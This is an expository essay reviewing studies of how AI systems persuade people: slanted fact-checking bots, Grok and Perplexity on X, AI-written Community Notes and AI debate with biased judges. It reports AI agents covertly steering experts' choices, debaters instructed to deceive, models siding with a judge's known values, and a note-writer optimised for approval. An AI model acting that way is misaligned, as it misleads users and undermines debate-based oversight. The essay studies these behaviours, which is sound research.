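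Covert influence can be much stronger when people have no firm view of their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 people who practise causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points, the agent favoured one of two defensible options. The researchers had picked the favoured option at random and did not tell the participants. Participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

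Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But these experts were not on a side that the agent could oppose, and nothing prompted them to look for bias. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

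## AI fact-checkers with a political identity

DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings changed what people believed about ChatGPT without changing how it behaved. Some fact-checking bots do have a political slant, and others have an owner or brand that people associate with one party.

### A left-wing bot and a right-wing bot

For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two slanted fact-checkers from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and both were instructed to express their side's principles. Every answer began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", followed by a short explanation with links coloured blue or red according to the source's politics. Both bots had to cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes where possible.

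The researchers used 132 recent political headlines. Half were true, and a separate group of raters judged that half of each kind favoured Democrats. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned one bot about four headlines and the other about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

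Participants saw examples of the outlets each bot would use, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most worked out which way each bot leaned without being told outright. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
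| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts therefore widened the gap in trust between true and false headlines by about 1.7 points in the first study and 1.9 in the second. No group rated the headlines twice without talking to a bot, so some of the change may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation, because trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after another.

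### When the bot's politics mattered

He and colleagues asked participants to place themselves and each bot on a seven-point political scale, and counted the steps between the two. They measured each participant's distance from a headline in a similar way, using the raters' judgements of which party it favoured.

Distance from the bot made no detectable difference to how much trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines it mattered only in the first study, and mainly when the headline favoured the other side. In the model for those headlines, each extra step between participant and bot changed the rise in trust by:

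0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

When a headline was four steps from the participant's own politics, each step of political distance between the participant and the bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points, so a bot four steps away would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared the participant's views. For headlines close to the participant's politics, the formula gives a slightly larger gain in trust for more distant bots, but near and distant bots did not differ significantly in a direct comparison.

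Bayesian reasoning could justify part of this pattern, since a Republican can reasonably suspect that a left-wing bot would call a pro-Democratic headline true whether or not it was. But by the same reasoning, Republicans should also discount a left-wing bot that calls a pro-Republican headline false, and there was no sign that people did this.

Participants rated the bots' politics after the task, so disagreement with a verdict could have caused the perceived political distance, rather than the reverse. He and colleagues also compared the bots by their built-in slant, which participants' reactions could not affect. By that measure, trust in true headlines rose more with the friendly bot, a difference that was statistically significant but tiny. In a random pair of ratings, one from each bot, the friendly bot's would show the larger rise only 11 percentage points more often than the smaller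 one.

This is much less than the 28% loss of persuasion after DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning, perhaps because He and colleagues did not explicitly accuse the bots of bias. Participants had to infer a slant from a list of news outlets. The slanted bots also linked to evidence, cited some of the same fact-checkers and were usually right, so participants who expected the other side's bot to distort the news would have seen little distortion.

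### Wrong verdicts

People also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. In both studies, calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as confirming it raised trust. People were harder to mislead about false headlines. In the first study, calling a false headline true changed trust roughly half as much as calling it false did, and in the second study, roughly a third as much.

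Wrong verdicts were uncommon, so these averages rest on fewer ratings. The left-wing bot correctly labelled about nine in ten headlines of either kind. The right-wing bot was slightly less accurate and correctly labelled 80% to 86% of the true headlines.

The benefit of such a bot depends heavily on its accuracy. If the first study's averages held for a bot that always answered "True" or "False", being right 90% of the time would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by about 1.4 points. Being right half the time would widen it by only about 0.15 points, because wrong verdicts would do almost as much harm as correct ones did good.

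Distrust would improve discernment if people resisted the other side's bot more when it was wrong than when it was right. The main statistical model in the study by He and colleagues cannot show whether people did this, because it estimates a single effect of political distance across right and wrong verdicts.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The model labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled 3 true, 4 false and 13 uncertain.

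Reading ChatGPT's fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while fact-checks written by humans widened it by 18 points. Most of the human fact-checkers' advantage came from increasing belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and ChatGPT could seldom help in that way.

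Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. In the study by He and colleagues, bots lowered belief in false headlines by calling them unverifiable. The wording may explain the difference, since ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information about it, which readers could take as mild support.

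He and colleagues attribute their better results partly to web search and to instructions written for fact-checking, neither of which the older ChatGPT had. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to how well current fact-checkers work, but in both studies, AI verdicts influenced people whether or not the verdicts were correct.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

The bots in He and colleagues' study had no reputation, whereas Grok was well known for its politics before most people asked it to check a post. Its developer, Elon Musk's xAI, promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Perplexity, the other bot that users could tag on X in 2025, had no comparable link to a party.

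In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed every English-language fact-check request sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests, slightly more than *Fact-check?* cites, made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

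Republicans who chose Grok still got unwelcome verdicts. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary users have shown the same tendency, so it is not evidence that the bots are biased. But the bots could still look biased to a Republican who keeps seeing Republican posts marked false.

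Both bots made many questionable calls. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* reports a smaller gap between Grok and the humans, on a different number of posts. Versions of Grok that developers access without going through X did about as well as the humans. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites a finding from the study's first version that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that X's volunteer fact-checkers had judged misleading.

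Renault and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

The split may have arisen because one party rejected Grok's evidence, or because one party trusted Grok more than it would trust an unnamed bot. It suggests that a well-known name can matter more than an actual slant, since He and colleagues deliberately gave their bots a political slant and it made little difference.

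Grok's reputation also differs from how its answers come across when they are unlabeled. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious questions as the most left-wing of the major models, although the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the ratings ranks OpenAI's models as the most left-wing. Democrats who distrust Grok because of its owner may therefore be discounting answers they would like under another name.

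*How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* reports an experiment in which people's opinions of a flagged news story depended on whether the AI fact-checker came from the United States or China. Part of this effect came from how credible people considered the fact-checker.

A bot's fact-check on X may mostly inform the person who asked for it, although a public reply could in principle correct everyone in the conversation. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests to Grok in many languages from March to May 2025. They classified 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim, a higher share than Renault and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies sampled and classified requests differently. About 80% of the requests were replies to existing posts, and 77% of users asked Grok only once. Grok's answers usually reached small audiences.

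### Whether Republicans accept AI fact-checks

Many Republicans distrust professional fact-checkers, so an AI fact-checker could help if they see it as more neutral. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested this in three experiments with 3,978 people. Some participants read fact-checks they believed humans had produced. Others learned that an AI had written the fact-check or had retrieved one written by a human.

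The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew an AI was involved, including people who had no favourable view of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias when they knew about the AI. Neither kind of fact-check changed how people felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought the politicians were.

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann studied behaviour rather than belief. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans scrolled through a simulated Facebook feed. In the posts, fictional Republicans endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, twelve of them misleading and five true. Some posts carried a label with a correction or confirmation from fact-checkers, other users or an AI. Participants could like, share, comment on or ignore each post.

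Participants who engaged with at least one post engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. An AI label reduced this by 2.3 percentage points and a label from other users by 2.1 points. The fact-checkers' label reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the AI and fact-checker labels was small, at 1.3 points, but it remained when Hegemann included all participants and when the sample was weighted to resemble Republicans nationally.

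Labels also improved discernment. Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 percentage points more often than with misleading ones when there were no labels, and 4.4 points more often when there were labels from any source. But Hegemann counted every comment as engagement, so a comment calling a post false would count the same as one praising it. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind about what Trump had said.

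Hegemann had predicted that AI would do worse than fact-checkers, because an AI label had made Republicans more willing to share false stories in a 2020 experiment. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than the alternatives, though Hegemann did not ask them about this in the experiment.

This seems to contradict the study that the University of Colorado Boulder described, in which AI did better than human fact-checkers mainly among progressives, while conservatives paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. That study had 370 participants in the United States and Britain and used news from 2020 and 2022. A sample that size could easily miss an advantage as small as the one Hegemann found. People's experience of AI also changed a great deal between the two studies, which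 measured different things.

The studies found that AI fact-checks do not generally fail with conservatives, but their results differ on whether AI does better than human fact-checkers. Any advantage for AI among Republicans appears to be small.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, offers evidence on how people across the political spectrum judge AI corrections outside an experiment. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to add AI writers, whose notes carry a label that raters can see.

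For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built one such writer, which posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. They inferred each volunteer's politics from earlier ratings and scored a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. Their model gives these averages:

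| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Right-leaning raters showed no sign of rejecting the AI's notes, which they considered about as helpful as the human ones. The other raters clearly preferred the AI's notes, which raised the average rating but also widened the gap between left and right from about 0.03 to 0.11.

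The AI label may not explain the wider gap, because the notes also differed. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC, CNN and Snopes several times as often as human writers did, while humans more often cited posts on X. Right-leaning raters may have reacted to those sources. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show raters the same notes with and without the label.

Raters could also give reasons for their judgements. In ratings that were at least partly negative, on posts with both kinds of note, they called the AI's notes argumentative or biased 15% of the time, compared with 22% for human notes. They were more likely to say the AI's notes were unnecessary (37% against 26%). Li and Bakker found this often happened when the AI mistook a joke or personal opinion for a factual claim.

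Notes by AI writers in general also win agreement across political lines. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 31,464 AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. For notes on political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%.

These comparisons favour the AI partly because AI and human writers worked on different posts. AI writers could choose only from posts that users had already flagged, while human volunteers could write about any post. Li and Bakker found that, on the same posts, X displayed 13.1% of their AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI's notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which counts against a note in X's system. Among volunteers who rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

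By June 2026, AI was writing most of the notes that X displayed. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer, built by X's own team, produced 52% of them. This writer uses Grok models, one of which the team trained further on Community Notes data. Any political bias in Grok may not matter much, because X does not display notes that only one side likes.

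The drawback of this rule is that if one side sees an accurate note as hostile, its raters can keep it from the public, including people on their own side who would have accepted it. The note then has no effect, even if most readers would have given it some weight.

The writer also learns from this rule. According to Miller and colleagues, it uses past ratings to predict which posts are likely to get a successful note, discards drafts that raters would probably dislike and deletes published notes that are doing badly. Like RLHF, this optimises the system for human approval. An AI can win approval from both sides by writing accurate, neutral notes or by avoiding subjects on which one side would reject the truth. The share of its notes that X displays would be high in either case.

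Helpfulness ratings, like ratings of bias, do not show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Choosing a fact-checker from one's own side

In He and colleagues' second study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-wing bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. People had only the list of outlets to judge by, so some may have chosen the outlets they considered more reliable, whatever their politics. They also couldn't choose a neutral bot.

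In the first study, where everyone had to use both bots, the unfriendly bot was nearly as persuasive as the friendly one. When given a choice, most liberals and conservatives avoided the unfriendly bot.

How much this reduces people's accuracy depends on whether their preferred bot would give the same verdict. In this study it usually would, because both bots were mostly accurate. A conservative who chose the right-wing bot lost a few percentage points of accuracy, mainly on true headlines.

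One result hints at another drawback. Conservatives and liberals initially trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After correct verdicts, this was still true in the first study, but in the second, where people had chosen their own bot, conservatives trusted the headlines less than liberals did. The right-wing bot's extra mistakes cannot explain this, because the comparison left out wrong verdicts. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites such as Snopes may explain some of the partisan differences, but the bots cited those sites in both studies.

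The choice of bot makes more difference on X. Among posts that both Grok and Perplexity checked, Renault and colleagues found that the bots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of the posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so the answer a user got depended on which bot they asked.

Some people avoid fact-checks. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants decide whether to reveal ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, about half opened nearly all the fact-checks, and the rest opened an average of seven or eight out of 40. Participants who opened a fact-check were more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. People may have been more inclined to check stories they already found believable, so this does not show that the fact-checks misled them.

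Chatbots may also draw people away from fact-checking that requires agreement between the two sides, such as Community Notes on X. Grok's answers don't require that agreement. In a working paper described by the news publication Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok became available on X.

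## AI debates before judges with strong prior beliefs

Unlike someone who asks Grok about a post, a debate judge hears arguments for each answer, including the one the judge least wants to accept. Researchers first tested debate on judges who had no opinion about the question, and later on judges who did.

### Judges with no side to take

When Michael and colleagues replaced human experts with GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, probably in part because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a clumsy lie but may never lose their doubts about an honest consultant. If so, suspicion is part of the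 reason judges rejected GPT-4's correct answers about a quarter of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested more persuasive AIs on the same kind of question about science-fiction stories. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. Having an opposing debater may therefore matter more as models get better at arguing.

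Judges in both experiments had reason to expect deception. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, so they knew that one side of every debate was defending a wrong answer. They found consultancies harder to judge because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Khan and colleagues did not tell judges whether a consultant was defending the right answer, and instructed them to trust only quotations that software had matched to the story.

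The original proposal for debate would have judges rule against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters also make mistakes. Their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway, so dishonest debaters could also win by persuading the judge that the honest debater had lied.

Judges knew that an expert might be defending the wrong answer, but they had no side of their own for the expert to oppose. This kind of suspicion differs from thinking that a source is hostile.

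### Debates about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people had strong views, the Covid-19 pandemic. They surveyed 650 Americans about it and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, both before and after three rounds with one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate). They could ask questions in both formats. GPT-4o was instructed that winning mattered more than absolute honesty, and was given web sources for both sides, including misinformation for the false one. Judges could not read the underlying articles, so they had to take much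 of the evidence on trust.

Many claims did not divide people along the usual lines. For example, a person can misjudge the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, whatever they think of masks in general. Both groups therefore started with similar accuracy. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each method.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Gap in final accuracy |
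|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. In consultancy, mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics more accurate, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The paper's abstract reports figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the gaps between debate and consultancy but could be misread as the gains from debate itself.

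The paper also reports two p-values for the sceptics' 4.7-point gap, p = 0.2 (non-significant) in the text and p < 0.01 in a figure caption. The first is more plausible, because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with about 220 sessions of each method.

A larger problem is that only some of the judges took part in both halves of the experiment. All 68 did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at weighing arguments. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, but those answers do not measure how well someone responds to an argument. Some of debate's ten-point advantage may come from this selection.

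### When the consultant disagreed with the judge

In about half the consultancies, GPT-4o happened to defend the answer that the judge had rejected. If people dismiss an AI that contradicts them, few of these judges should have changed their answer. The table gives the share of judges who changed their answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | All | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
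| Wrong | Disagreed, and was right | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Right | Disagreed, and was wrong | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Right | Agreed, and was right | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| Wrong | Agreed, and was wrong | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched to the consultant's answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which it disagreed with them. People who refused to update would have kept their first answer nearly every time, so these figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that disagreement often triggered resistance.

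The judges' main problem was telling correct consultants from wrong ones. A correct consultant persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong, and a wrong consultant persuaded 50.7% of those who had started out right. The gap between these rates was 24 percentage points. It would have been 100 points if the judges had always told the two apart, and zero if they had decided by tossing a coin.

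Judges were slightly less accurate after these sessions than before, even though correct consultants were more persuasive than wrong ones, because more judges had started with the right answer than with the wrong one. Correct consultants changed the minds of 62 of the 83 judges who started out wrong, while wrong consultants misled 71 of the 140 who started out right. Of the 133 judges who switched, 47% ended up with the right answer, compared with 77% of the 90 who did not switch.

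Sceptics were better than mainstream judges at telling correct arguments from wrong ones, with a gap of 33 points compared with 17. They accepted correct arguments almost as readily as mainstream judges did and resisted wrong ones more. A general wariness of official-sounding claims might explain this, but the groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Consultants arguing for wrong answers were much more successful here than GPT-4 had been in the story experiment. The models and judges differed, but the story judges also saw verified quotations, while these judges had only the consultant's account of medical papers.

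### How an opponent helped

Debate's clearest benefit was that fewer judges gave up a correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. In a debate, an opponent can raise objections that the judge would otherwise have to think of alone.

The results are less encouraging for judges who began at least 70% confident. Debate again protected correct answers, with 13.1% of those who had been right switching to the wrong answer, compared with 26.7% in consultancy. But debate corrected only 33.3% of confident mistakes, while consultancy corrected 41.9%. That difference was not significant, but a plausible explanation is that a debate gives every mistaken judge an advocate, who supplies new reasons for the mistake and answers the other side's objections.

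Debate also gave judges a more accurate sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The score after consultancy was worse than the 0.25 that judges would have received by reporting 50% confidence in every answer.

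### Wrong beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues avoided the selection problem by having each person take part in only one session. They also chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have built aircraft that can fly reliably at the speed of sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general statements. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research on them and gave up.

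Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. About half the judges in each experiment started with the true general belief and half with the false one. The beliefs were weak, though, and average confidence in the specific answer was about 58 out of 100. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

Accuracy among the 92 people who judged a debate alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. Carro and colleagues do not report a test directly comparing the two methods for human judges. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' changes is harder to attribute to chance.

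The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement. It cannot explain most of it, because 19 people switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. Random switching from that starting accuracy would have produced about three switches to the right answer for every two to the wrong one.

Including two other experiments, in which people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, gives a fairer estimate of the benefit. Accuracy before the discussion rose by 11.0 points in one and 3.8 points in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of ten points instead of sixteen.

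Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with false general beliefs who judged alone, although Irving and Askell had worried that debate might worsen the errors of heavily biased judges. The increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and most of these judges still chose the wrong answer after hearing a good case against it.

### Confidence and related questions

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy and from 58 to 68 in debate, and both increases were significant. A developer who used people's confident answers from consultancy as training data could therefore be selecting for persuasiveness.

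After a debate, confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the people who judged alone with those who later deliberated, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who used only these would have to discard nearly three quarters of the data. People who were less confident before the debate improved more, by about four points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

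Another group of 89 people watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who learned that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights might be asked about an aircraft accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question and 58.4% on the new one, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar final accuracy of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the confidence interval for the difference between them runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are also compatible with much weaker transfer.

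### Panels and voting

If judges have different biases, a developer can ask several of them and take a vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping 216 people who had already given their judgements into 72 artificial panels of three. The members of each panel had read the same debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028), but weighted voting got only two more panels out of 72 right than simple voting did.

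Most of this gain came from the debate. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

Individual judges in these experiments were right about 59% of the time after the debate. At that accuracy, the formula gives 63% for a panel, almost exactly what the panels achieved, so voting added only about four percentage points.

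Under the formula, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when *p* is below 50%. After the debate, people who had started with the false general belief were right 44% of the time, and a panel of three such people would be right about 41% of the time. Actual panels where most members started with the false belief were right 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% where most started with the true one. A vote cannot remove a bias that most of the panel shares, so it matters more to recruit judges who disagree with one another than to recruit many judges.

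Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people talked through the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose by five points. In another, 105 people each deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy did not change significantly (54.3% before and 57.1% after), but their confidence also rose by five points.

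Replacing human judges with AI is not a reliable way to avoid human bias. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, it was right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. But when Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models may partly have been following the instruction to hold the belief rather than being convinced of it.

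### Prior belief and perceived hostility

None of these four studies randomly assigned human judges to believe the AI was hostile. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. compared people with different beliefs about the subject. A vaccine sceptic may consider GPT-4o neutral, and someone with no view on vaccines may think it works for the other party.

A mistaken prior belief and distrust of the source can lead to similar verdicts. Suppose one judge gives a claim a 20% chance of being true but trusts the AI, so a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 9 and the judge ends at 69%. Another judge starts at 50% but suspects the AI of inventing evidence, so the same evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.7 and the judge ends at 63%.

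The difference appears when the AI presents a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength. The trusting judge moves to 95% and the suspicious one only to 74%. More good evidence can therefore overcome a mistaken belief fairly quickly, but it has much less effect on a judge who distrusts its source. Debate's gains among judges with wrong beliefs may not extend to judges who think the AI is biased against them.

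An experiment could test this by combining two existing designs. Researchers could randomly give some judges DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning that ChatGPT is biased against their party, then assign all the judges to a debate or a consultancy on questions with known answers. If an opponent protects against the effects of distrust, the warning should reduce accuracy less in debate than in consultancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65%, the researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgements in each group, three times as many as Rahman and colleagues collected for each method. They would need even more to show that the drop was smaller in debate than in consultancy.

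### Whether an AI on each side solves the problem

If a judge has no prior view, distrusting both debaters equally need not change the verdict, because even a heavily discounted version of the better case should be enough to decide it. Equal distrust does more harm if the judge already leans towards the wrong answer. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a 30% chance, and the two sides' arguments, taken at face value, would together triple its odds. A judge who trusts both debaters ends at 56% and chooses correctly. If the judge discounts both so heavily that the odds rise by only a fifth, the probability reaches 34% and the verdict stays wrong. In experiments where judges must choose between two answers, a judge who believes neither side has little to go on except their prior belief.

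A judge who mainly distrusts the debater arguing against the judge's own view may also be quicker to believe an accusation that this debater has lied. Even without such suspicion, judges sometimes missed good arguments. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held.

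Developers could tell judges that the same model is arguing both sides and that the copies were assigned their answers at random. Judges would then have no reason to think the AI had chosen to oppose them, but they could still suspect it of arguing better for the side it prefers. There is some evidence that models do this. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models took on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when defending the view they had originally expressed. But in direct comparisons, another AI rated their arguments against that view as higher in quality, so it is unclear how a human judge would respond.

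The same experiment gives a reason not to let debaters choose their own answers. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's original view, the model tended to pick the side that suited the judge. Two debaters who know a judge's politics could therefore both defend the answer the judge already prefers. The judge would not see either debater as hostile, but would also hear no argument for the other answer.
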